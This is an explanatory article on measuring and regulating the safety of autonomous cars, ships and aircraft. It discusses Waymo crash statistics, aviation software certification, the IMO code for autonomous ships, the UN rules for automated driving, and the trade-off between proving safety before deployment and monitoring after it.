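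Independent researchers may struggle to keep up with crash reports, even for Waymo. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting minor damage, which brings the rules closer to those for human drivers but makes newer records differ from older ones. Teoh and colleagues read every crash description, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow.

### Deaths and faster roads

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it says it has not driven far enough. A rough calculation supports this. American traffic killed 1.20 people per 100 million miles in 2024, a rate that would produce about 3.3 deaths in 271.3 million miles. A fleet that was no safer than average would still have a 4 per cent chance of no deaths and a 16 per cent chance of no more than one, so a single fatal crash is enough to make the record inconclusive.

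At least one fatal crash has involved a Waymo car. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a person in another vehicle. The Waymo car did not cause the crash, but a count of fatal crashes regardless of fault has to include it. The national rate of fatal crashes also covers rural roads and freeways, so it is not a proper benchmark for city streets.

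From April to June 2026, Waymo added roughly 4 million miles a week. At that pace it would reach a billion miles around the end of 2029. The national rate would imply 12 deaths over that distance. If Waymo's true death rate were 80 per cent lower, the difference would probably be clear by then.

Waymo has simulated what its software would have done in real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about familiar dangers, but it does not cover crashes that only software would cause, because human drivers caused all the crashes in the study.

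The 95 per cent reduction in serious injuries is the best available guide to the effect on deaths, but it covers only surface streets. Waymo excludes freeways from the comparison because it has too few miles on them. Traffic is much faster there, so an error is more likely to kill, and one of Waymo's 2026 recalls concerned cars that might enter closed construction zones on freeways at speed. The record also includes little driving in snow, because it seldom snows in the five areas.

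### Software that changes while the miles accumulate

Waymo's vehicles drove the 271.3 million miles on many successive software versions. Jang's actuarial paper treats each new version as an abrupt change in the risk that an insurer covers. Human drivers as a group change much more gradually.

Waymo's overall results have been steady. Kusano (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles*, found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. Waymo reported 82 per cent fewer at about 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported the same figure at 220 million. Each figure includes all the earlier miles, which hides some variation, but a large deterioration would show. If the reduction had fallen to 70 per cent during the latest 51 million miles, the overall figure would have dropped to just under 80 per cent.

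A single release is much harder to judge. Suppose a release is used for nine weeks, during which the fleet drives 4 million miles a week without a serious crash. By the rule of three, its rate could still be as high as 3 in 36 million miles, or 0.08 per million. That is well below the human benchmark of 0.21, but more than seven times Waymo's average. A release could therefore be several times as dangerous as its predecessors without anyone noticing from serious crashes alone, and the company would replace it before there were enough crashes to show the difference.

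Waymo replies that it assesses every release before using it, and that researchers routinely pool data from different versions of a safety technology, such as automatic emergency braking from several manufacturers. Pooled data can show whether the service has been safer than human drivers so far, but they provide less evidence about the safety of Waymo's latest release.

Insurers face a similar difficulty when an operator enters a new city. As in the correction for the optimiser's curse, they move the city's own rate towards an average, here that of other cities. The weight on the city's own rate, Z, rises from 0 towards 1 as the city builds up experience. In Jang's analysis of 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas, Z was between 0.12 and 0.46. So even where Waymo was established, more than half of each estimate came from the other cities. This works well if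 driving in the new city resembles driving in the old ones. Jang tried to measure that resemblance from road layouts, population and crash records, but calculated that it would take about twelve cities to show whether using this measure improves the estimates.

### Ships and aircraft

There is no public record of distance travelled and accidents for autonomous ships like the one Waymo has for its cars. The evidence is mostly from trials and single voyages. In 2022 the gas carrier *Prism Courage* sailed from Texas to South Korea, and a navigation system from the Korean company Avikus steered it for about half of the 20,000-kilometre journey. Avikus said the system had avoided other ships about 100 times. A crew was aboard throughout, and nobody can tell how many of those encounters would have ended in a collision without the system.

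Complete losses of ships are too rare to be much help in measuring safety. The world loses a few dozen large ships a year out of roughly 100,000, or about one in 3,000. An operator would need some 9,000 ship-years without a loss to show that autonomous ships were no worse, which would take a fleet of 30 ships 300 years. Less severe accidents would allow a comparison sooner. If one conventional ship in 100 had a collision or grounding each year, the same fleet could show that it was no worse after 10 years without one.

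A short trial can still expose a bad controller. The best learned controllers in the Singapore Strait simulations collided in 1 to 3 per cent of passages. At a rate of 1 per cent, a trial of 300 passages would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one collision.

Aviation keeps excellent accident records, but almost all of them concern conventional automation. No airliner in service is known to have a neural network in its main flight controls, so there is no accident rate for such aircraft to compare with the rate for conventional ones.

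The best-known flights with learned control were military. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the American X-62A, a modified F-16, made 21 test flights with software trained by machine learning, including mock dogfights against a human pilot. Safety pilots were aboard and could take over. By the rule of three, 21 flights without a crash show only that the risk of a crash is below about one in seven per flight. That upper limit is more than a million times the fatality risk on commercial jets. The engineers also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during this period, so the 21 flights did not all test the same system.

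## What ships, aircraft and road vehicles must show before they may operate

No test can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion hours, so regulators must rely on other evidence. Aviation authorities require nearly all of it before an aircraft carries passengers, while American road regulators act mostly after a car is on the road. A new international code for shipping combines prior approval with testing in service, but it is voluntary.

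### Aircraft: tracing code to requirements

American and European rules for airliners classify failures by their worst effect. A failure that could destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", and no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it is.

| Worst effect of a failure | Highest accepted rate per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |
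| Hazardous: perhaps a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |

Engineers can estimate such rates for pumps and sensors from service records. Software doesn't wear out, and nobody can test it for long enough to measure such a rate, so regulators ask how the developers wrote and checked it instead of asking for a failure rate. The usual guide is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. It sets 71 objectives for a Level A program and 26 for Level D, the lowest level that has any.

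Most of the objectives depend on tracing. Developers break down what the system must do into detailed software requirements and write code for each one. They must be able to trace every requirement to its code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If a program unlocks the brakes when the wheels are turning and the aircraft's weight is on them, testers need at least three cases, one where both conditions are true and two where only one is true.

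All this shows that the code matches the requirements, but it can't show that the requirements are right, as the A320 runway overrun in Warsaw demonstrated.

A developer would learn very little from applying the same checks to a neural network. The code is mostly a short loop that multiplies and adds numbers, so a handful of images may be enough to run every line. The network's behavior depends on weights set by training, often millions of them, and engineers cannot trace any single weight to a requirement it meets.

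### Learning assurance

The European regulator EASA has proposed "learning assurance", which moves the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. EASA developed it in a series of concept papers, including a long one in March 2024. For a network that finds runways in camera images, the process runs roughly like this:

1. Developers state what the network must do and in which conditions, for example how precisely it must locate a runway and in what visibility.
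2. They write requirements for the data, such as how many runways, seasons and angles of approach the images must cover. They then collect and label the images, look for errors and gaps, and keep separate sets for training, for choosing between versions and for the final test.
3. They choose the network's structure and the measure of error that training will minimise, and record every choice so that someone else could repeat the training.
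4. They train the network and pick the best version.
5. They test it on images that played no part in training or selection, including distorted ones, and estimate how well the result will hold across the stated conditions.
6. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, which can mean rounding its weights, and check that it still behaves the same way.
7. They test it against the original requirements, and check separately that the data and training followed the plan.

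The trace now links a requirement to a set of images instead of a line of code. This would catch some weaknesses. For example, the runway images that Dario and colleagues used had no weather records, so a developer could not have shown in step 2 that the images covered the stated weather.

But the process cannot demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating even an error rate of one in a million would take about three million independent test images without an error. EASA therefore also wants monitors and backups around the network, and its papers begin with systems that assist or work alongside a person. In November 2025 it published a formal proposal based on this work for consultation, but an airliner flown by a neural network is still a long way off.

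The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" systems, which developers freeze before use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. Frozen systems are much easier to approve because engineers have tested the same version that flies. The FAA wants to start with uses where a failure would do little harm, and to rely on industry standards where it can. A joint group from EUROCAE, a European standards body, and SAE International began work on such a standard in 2019. The draft, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America, is meant to guide the development and approval of learned components, as DO-178C does for conventional aircraft software.

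Regulators can approve pilotless flight without settling any of this if the task is narrow enough. In October 2023 China certified the EHang EH216-S, a small electric aircraft that carries two passengers and no pilot, and in March 2025 it licensed two companies to operate it. The aircraft flies short preset routes while staff on the ground supervise, and following a preset route needs no learned component.

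### Ships: a voluntary code and a human master

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* took effect on 1 July 2026. It covers cargo ships, not passenger ships or warships, and can apply to a single function, such as automatic navigation on a ship with a full crew. IMO says the code will stay voluntary for at least two years. MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* reports plans for a working group in December 2026 to decide how members will gather experience, a binding code by July 2030, and entry into force on 1 January 2032. Until then, a ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, decides how much of the code to apply.

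The code requires the applicant to show the flag state a level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", but it sets no failure rate. The applicant does this in five steps: a preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval, and operation. The central document describes what the ship will do, where, in what weather and traffic, and which tasks people or software will perform. A risk assessment follows. The methods IMO lists for it include Leveson's, which identifies control actions that would be unsafe.

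The flag state may issue a provisional certificate once the separate systems have passed their tests, so the ship can start work in a limited area while full-scale testing continues. Simulation can support the full-scale tests but not replace them. An update that may affect the software's stability or security leads to a new survey. American robotaxi companies face nothing this strict when they change their software.

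If the ship leaves the conditions it was designed for, it must enter a fallback state that its designers defined and assessed in advance. IMO doesn't assume that stopping is safe, which is sensible because a stopped ship can drift. Depending on the risk, the ship may need more than one independent fallback.

A human master remains responsible for the ship at all times and must have the means to intervene. The master may be in a remote operations centre ashore only if nobody is on board. A ship with two engineers aboard therefore needs its master aboard too, which removes much of the saving from a small crew. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one can be in charge at a time.

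Each remote operations centre needs a certificate for every ship it operates, and its operators need qualifications at least equal to those of seafarers. If a company adds a second ship to a centre approved for one, the flag state may have to review the approval. Nobody made a comparable check when Waymo's fleet grew too large for the staff who answered requests from its cars.

Under the code, these operators should "always be able and prepared" to take over from the software without risk to the task, and should have ample time and information to do so. This is the code's weak point. Bainbridge argued that people who mostly watch are badly prepared to take over, and a written requirement does not make them better at it. IMO also asks for software that is transparent and explainable in all its decisions but sets no test for either, so flag states could judge the same neural network differently.

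NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* argues that a ship that really decides for itself removes people from the core of the operation, but a ship under constant human control may not count as autonomous. The industry seems to have chosen human control for now. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president of the classification society ABS, describes a shift from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported ones.

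The ships now in service fit that description. The Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland* and two electric barges for the grocery company ASKO started work in 2022 with crews aboard. The Japanese ferry *Olympia Dream Seto* began carrying passengers under automatic navigation in December 2025, also with a crew. *Reach Remote 1*, a 24-metre Norwegian vessel for underwater inspection, works with nobody aboard and operators ashore. All of them started under national arrangements before the IMO code existed. *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships* (Schuler, 2026) notes that most trials take place on shorter routes between ports, where help is close and the radio link is good. These trials therefore provide little evidence of how a crewless ship would perform in mid-ocean.

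### Cars: the safety case

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for self-driving cars. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries voted on the same text under two treaties. The first, a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, allows a vehicle approved in one country to be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the second, a 1998 agreement that does not require countries to recognise each other's approvals.

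The 1958 version is UN Regulation No. 185. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some small four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. It did not become law when governments voted for it. The United Nations circulated the text on 30 July (United Nations, 2026), and it will bind every party that doesn't object or opt out. The secretary of the working party behind the proposal expected it to take effect in January 2027, according to an AFP report carried by The Korea Herald.

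A car manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe enough. The rules set no single number that the car must reach, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A manufacturer might claim that its car handles pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vans at least as well as a good driver does. The argument would be that the car slows wherever its view is blocked, so that it can stop within the distance it can see. The evidence would be track tests, simulations and recordings from the street. An approval authority then looks for gaps, such as never having tested the car with a van parked on a bend.

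The standard is a "competent and careful human driver". This is stricter than matching the average driver, but there is no crash rate for careful drivers to compare a car with. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs leaves it to manufacturers to explain how they have interpreted the standard, and does not presume that any method is better than another. Two companies could therefore pass with different ideas of a careful driver.

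A safety case is also only as good as the people who write and check it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found the aircraft's safety case full of errors, and thought its writers had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. The Nimrod was a conventional aircraft, but a company that has spent billions on a robotaxi has at least as strong a reason to assume that its vehicle is safe.

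The UN rules partly guard against this. Authorities will audit the company's safety management, and the company must monitor its cars in service and report what it finds. According to a record on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters deliberately relied on these duties. Fleet-wide failures received less attention, and in October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for them, in a proposal listed on GlobalAutoRegs. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, calls the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

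### European approval and American recalls

The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles require a manufacturer to document that its system is free of unreasonable safety risks. When the EU adopted the rules in 2022, it limited approvals to small series, which for cars meant at most 1,500 of a type each year. The cap also limits how many cars can share one undiscovered fault.

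Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each approved vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer, that is responsible for how it drives. A person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for the car's driving while the system is in control. In June 2025 the government said it would bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027 and allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026.

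In the United States, no federal official approves a car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that it meets federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags but not how well software drives. Once cars are on sale, NHTSA collects crash reports, investigates possible defects, and can force a recall if it finds one that poses an unreasonable risk. On 31 July 2026 it began updating its guidance on automated driving, with possible chapters on safety cases and remote assistance, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The guidance is voluntary, and the comment period runs until July 2027.

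Some states add their own checks, such as California's permits. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. A suspension takes effect immediately, whereas a recall can leave the cars on the road while engineers look for a remedy. NHTSA's query into Waymo's school-bus recall shows how long it can take to find out whether a remedy has worked.

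### One system under three regimes

Suppose a company builds a neural network that spots other traffic in camera images and chooses a manoeuvre to avoid it. The company has run it for a million hours, in conditions just like those of normal use, without a dangerous error. By the rule of three, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 3 per million hours.

| | Airliner | Cargo ship | Car under the UN rules | Car in the United States |
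|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges it before use | Aviation authority | Flag state | Approval authority | The manufacturer, plus some states |
| Main evidence | Failure analysis, learning assurance | Risk assessment, full-scale tests | Safety case, audit | Compliance with equipment standards |
| After it enters service | Incident reports, orders to all operators | Surveys, including after major updates | Monitoring and reports | Crash reports, recalls |
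| Who answers for its actions | Airline and crew | Master | Depends on national law | Depends on state law |

If the system could fly an airliner into another aircraft, its failure would be catastrophic, and 3 per million hours is 3,000 times the accepted rate. The company would probably redesign it to give advice that the pilots can ignore. If the authority agrees that bad advice is then only a "major" failure, the accepted rate is 10 per million hours, which the same test record meets. The company must still satisfy the authority about its data and training.

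That reclassification depends on pilots noticing bad advice in time. Boeing made a similar assumption about MCAS and classed an unwanted movement of the tail in normal flight as "major". A system can therefore meet strict proof requirements before it operates even if they rest on a wrong assumption about pilots.

A ship that is under way for 6,000 hours a year would have at most one dangerous error in about 55 years, and many errors would do no damage in open water. A flag state could reasonably issue a provisional certificate for a quiet route with a master supervising the system. If the system then fails, the master, who may be in an office on shore, is legally responsible. The crew of a fishing boat in the ship's path bear the physical risk, and they had no say in the approval.

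For a car averaging 25 miles an hour, a million hours is 25 million miles. If every dangerous error caused a serious injury, the upper limit would be 0.12 serious crashes per million miles, below the human benchmark of 0.21 that Waymo uses. The company could cite this in its safety case as evidence that its car is better than the average driver. It could not make the same claim about deaths, because the death rate on American roads is only 0.012 per million miles. In most of the United States, it could start a service without convincing a regulator that its car is better on either measure.

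The million hours mean something different in each case because the conventional alternatives differ so much in safety. Airliners with human pilots are already extremely safe, so a new system can improve safety only a little but could reduce it a great deal. Human drivers leave far more room for improvement.

### Proof first, or deployment with monitoring

The argument for earlier deployment is that delay also kills people. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled what happens if America allows self-driving cars when they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. Waiting did not save a significant number of lives in any of their scenarios, and in many it led to hundreds of thousands more deaths over the following decades, partly because cars already in use improve faster.

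Their model takes it as given that the cars really are 10 per cent safer on the day they start. This is what nobody can show in advance for deaths. Suppose that human drivers would cause 100 deaths a year on the trips in question, and that a new system has a 70 per cent chance of halving them and a 30 per cent chance of doubling them. The expected number of deaths in the first year is

0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 200 = 95

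which is hardly better than leaving people to drive. If monitoring exposes a bad system after three months and the regulator withdraws it, the bad case falls to 50 deaths in the first quarter and 75 in the rest of the year:

0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 125 = 72.5

Nearly all of the benefit of early deployment in this example comes from being able to stop the deployment. That is possible only if harm is frequent enough to notice. If a fleet would have had one death a year with human drivers, three months of data can't show whether the death rate has doubled, so regulators would have to watch injuries, near misses and traffic violations instead. Someone must also be willing to act on the evidence. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA let the fleet keep flying even though it expected more crashes if the aircraft were not corrected.

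The number of deaths caused by delaying a safer system depends on how many miles it would have driven. Waymo drives about 4 million miles a week. At the national rate, human drivers would kill two or three people a year over that distance, so if Waymo's cars are 80 per cent less deadly, keeping them off the road for a year would lead to about two more deaths. Going by Waymo's own figures, it would also lead to about 40 more crashes with serious injuries. If robotaxis of the same quality drove a tenth of all American miles, a year's delay would lead to about 3,000 more deaths. Rules that keep a safe system small for ten years could therefore cause far more deaths than the few caused by a short pause for a small fleet.

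Supporters of strict proof can reply that an average doesn't show who is harmed. A pedestrian killed by a software error did not choose to take part in the experiment, and may not be someone a human driver would have hit. People accept this with vaccines and airbags, which also kill a few people while saving many more, but they do so after trials and with some confidence in the people running them. A company that hides a failure or plays it down can make people lose confidence in its competitors as well.

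The case for requiring strict proof seems very strong for airliners, because even a perfect controller could save few lives a year, while one bad software release could kill hundreds of people in a day. The case is weaker for small private aircraft, which crash far more often. In 2016 the FAA made it easier to fit these aircraft with optional safety equipment, such as instruments that warn of a stall, because the cost of full certification was keeping useful devices out of cockpits.

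Neither approach works especially well at sea yet. There are too few autonomous ships for monitoring to reveal much, and there is no agreed way to prove a machine-learning navigation system safe before it operates. Provisional certificates let a flag state start with one ship on one route, so they are probably the best part of the IMO code.

Road regulators could do something similar by tying the permitted size of a fleet to the evidence that it is safe. A company with 100 cars driving day and night would need about eight months without a serious crash to show that it was no worse than the human benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. The regulator could then allow 1,000 cars, which would produce the same amount of evidence in about three and a half weeks. One serious crash would lengthen the wait, even if another driver caused it. A major software release would have to restart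 at least part of the count, which companies would dislike because they release software every few weeks.
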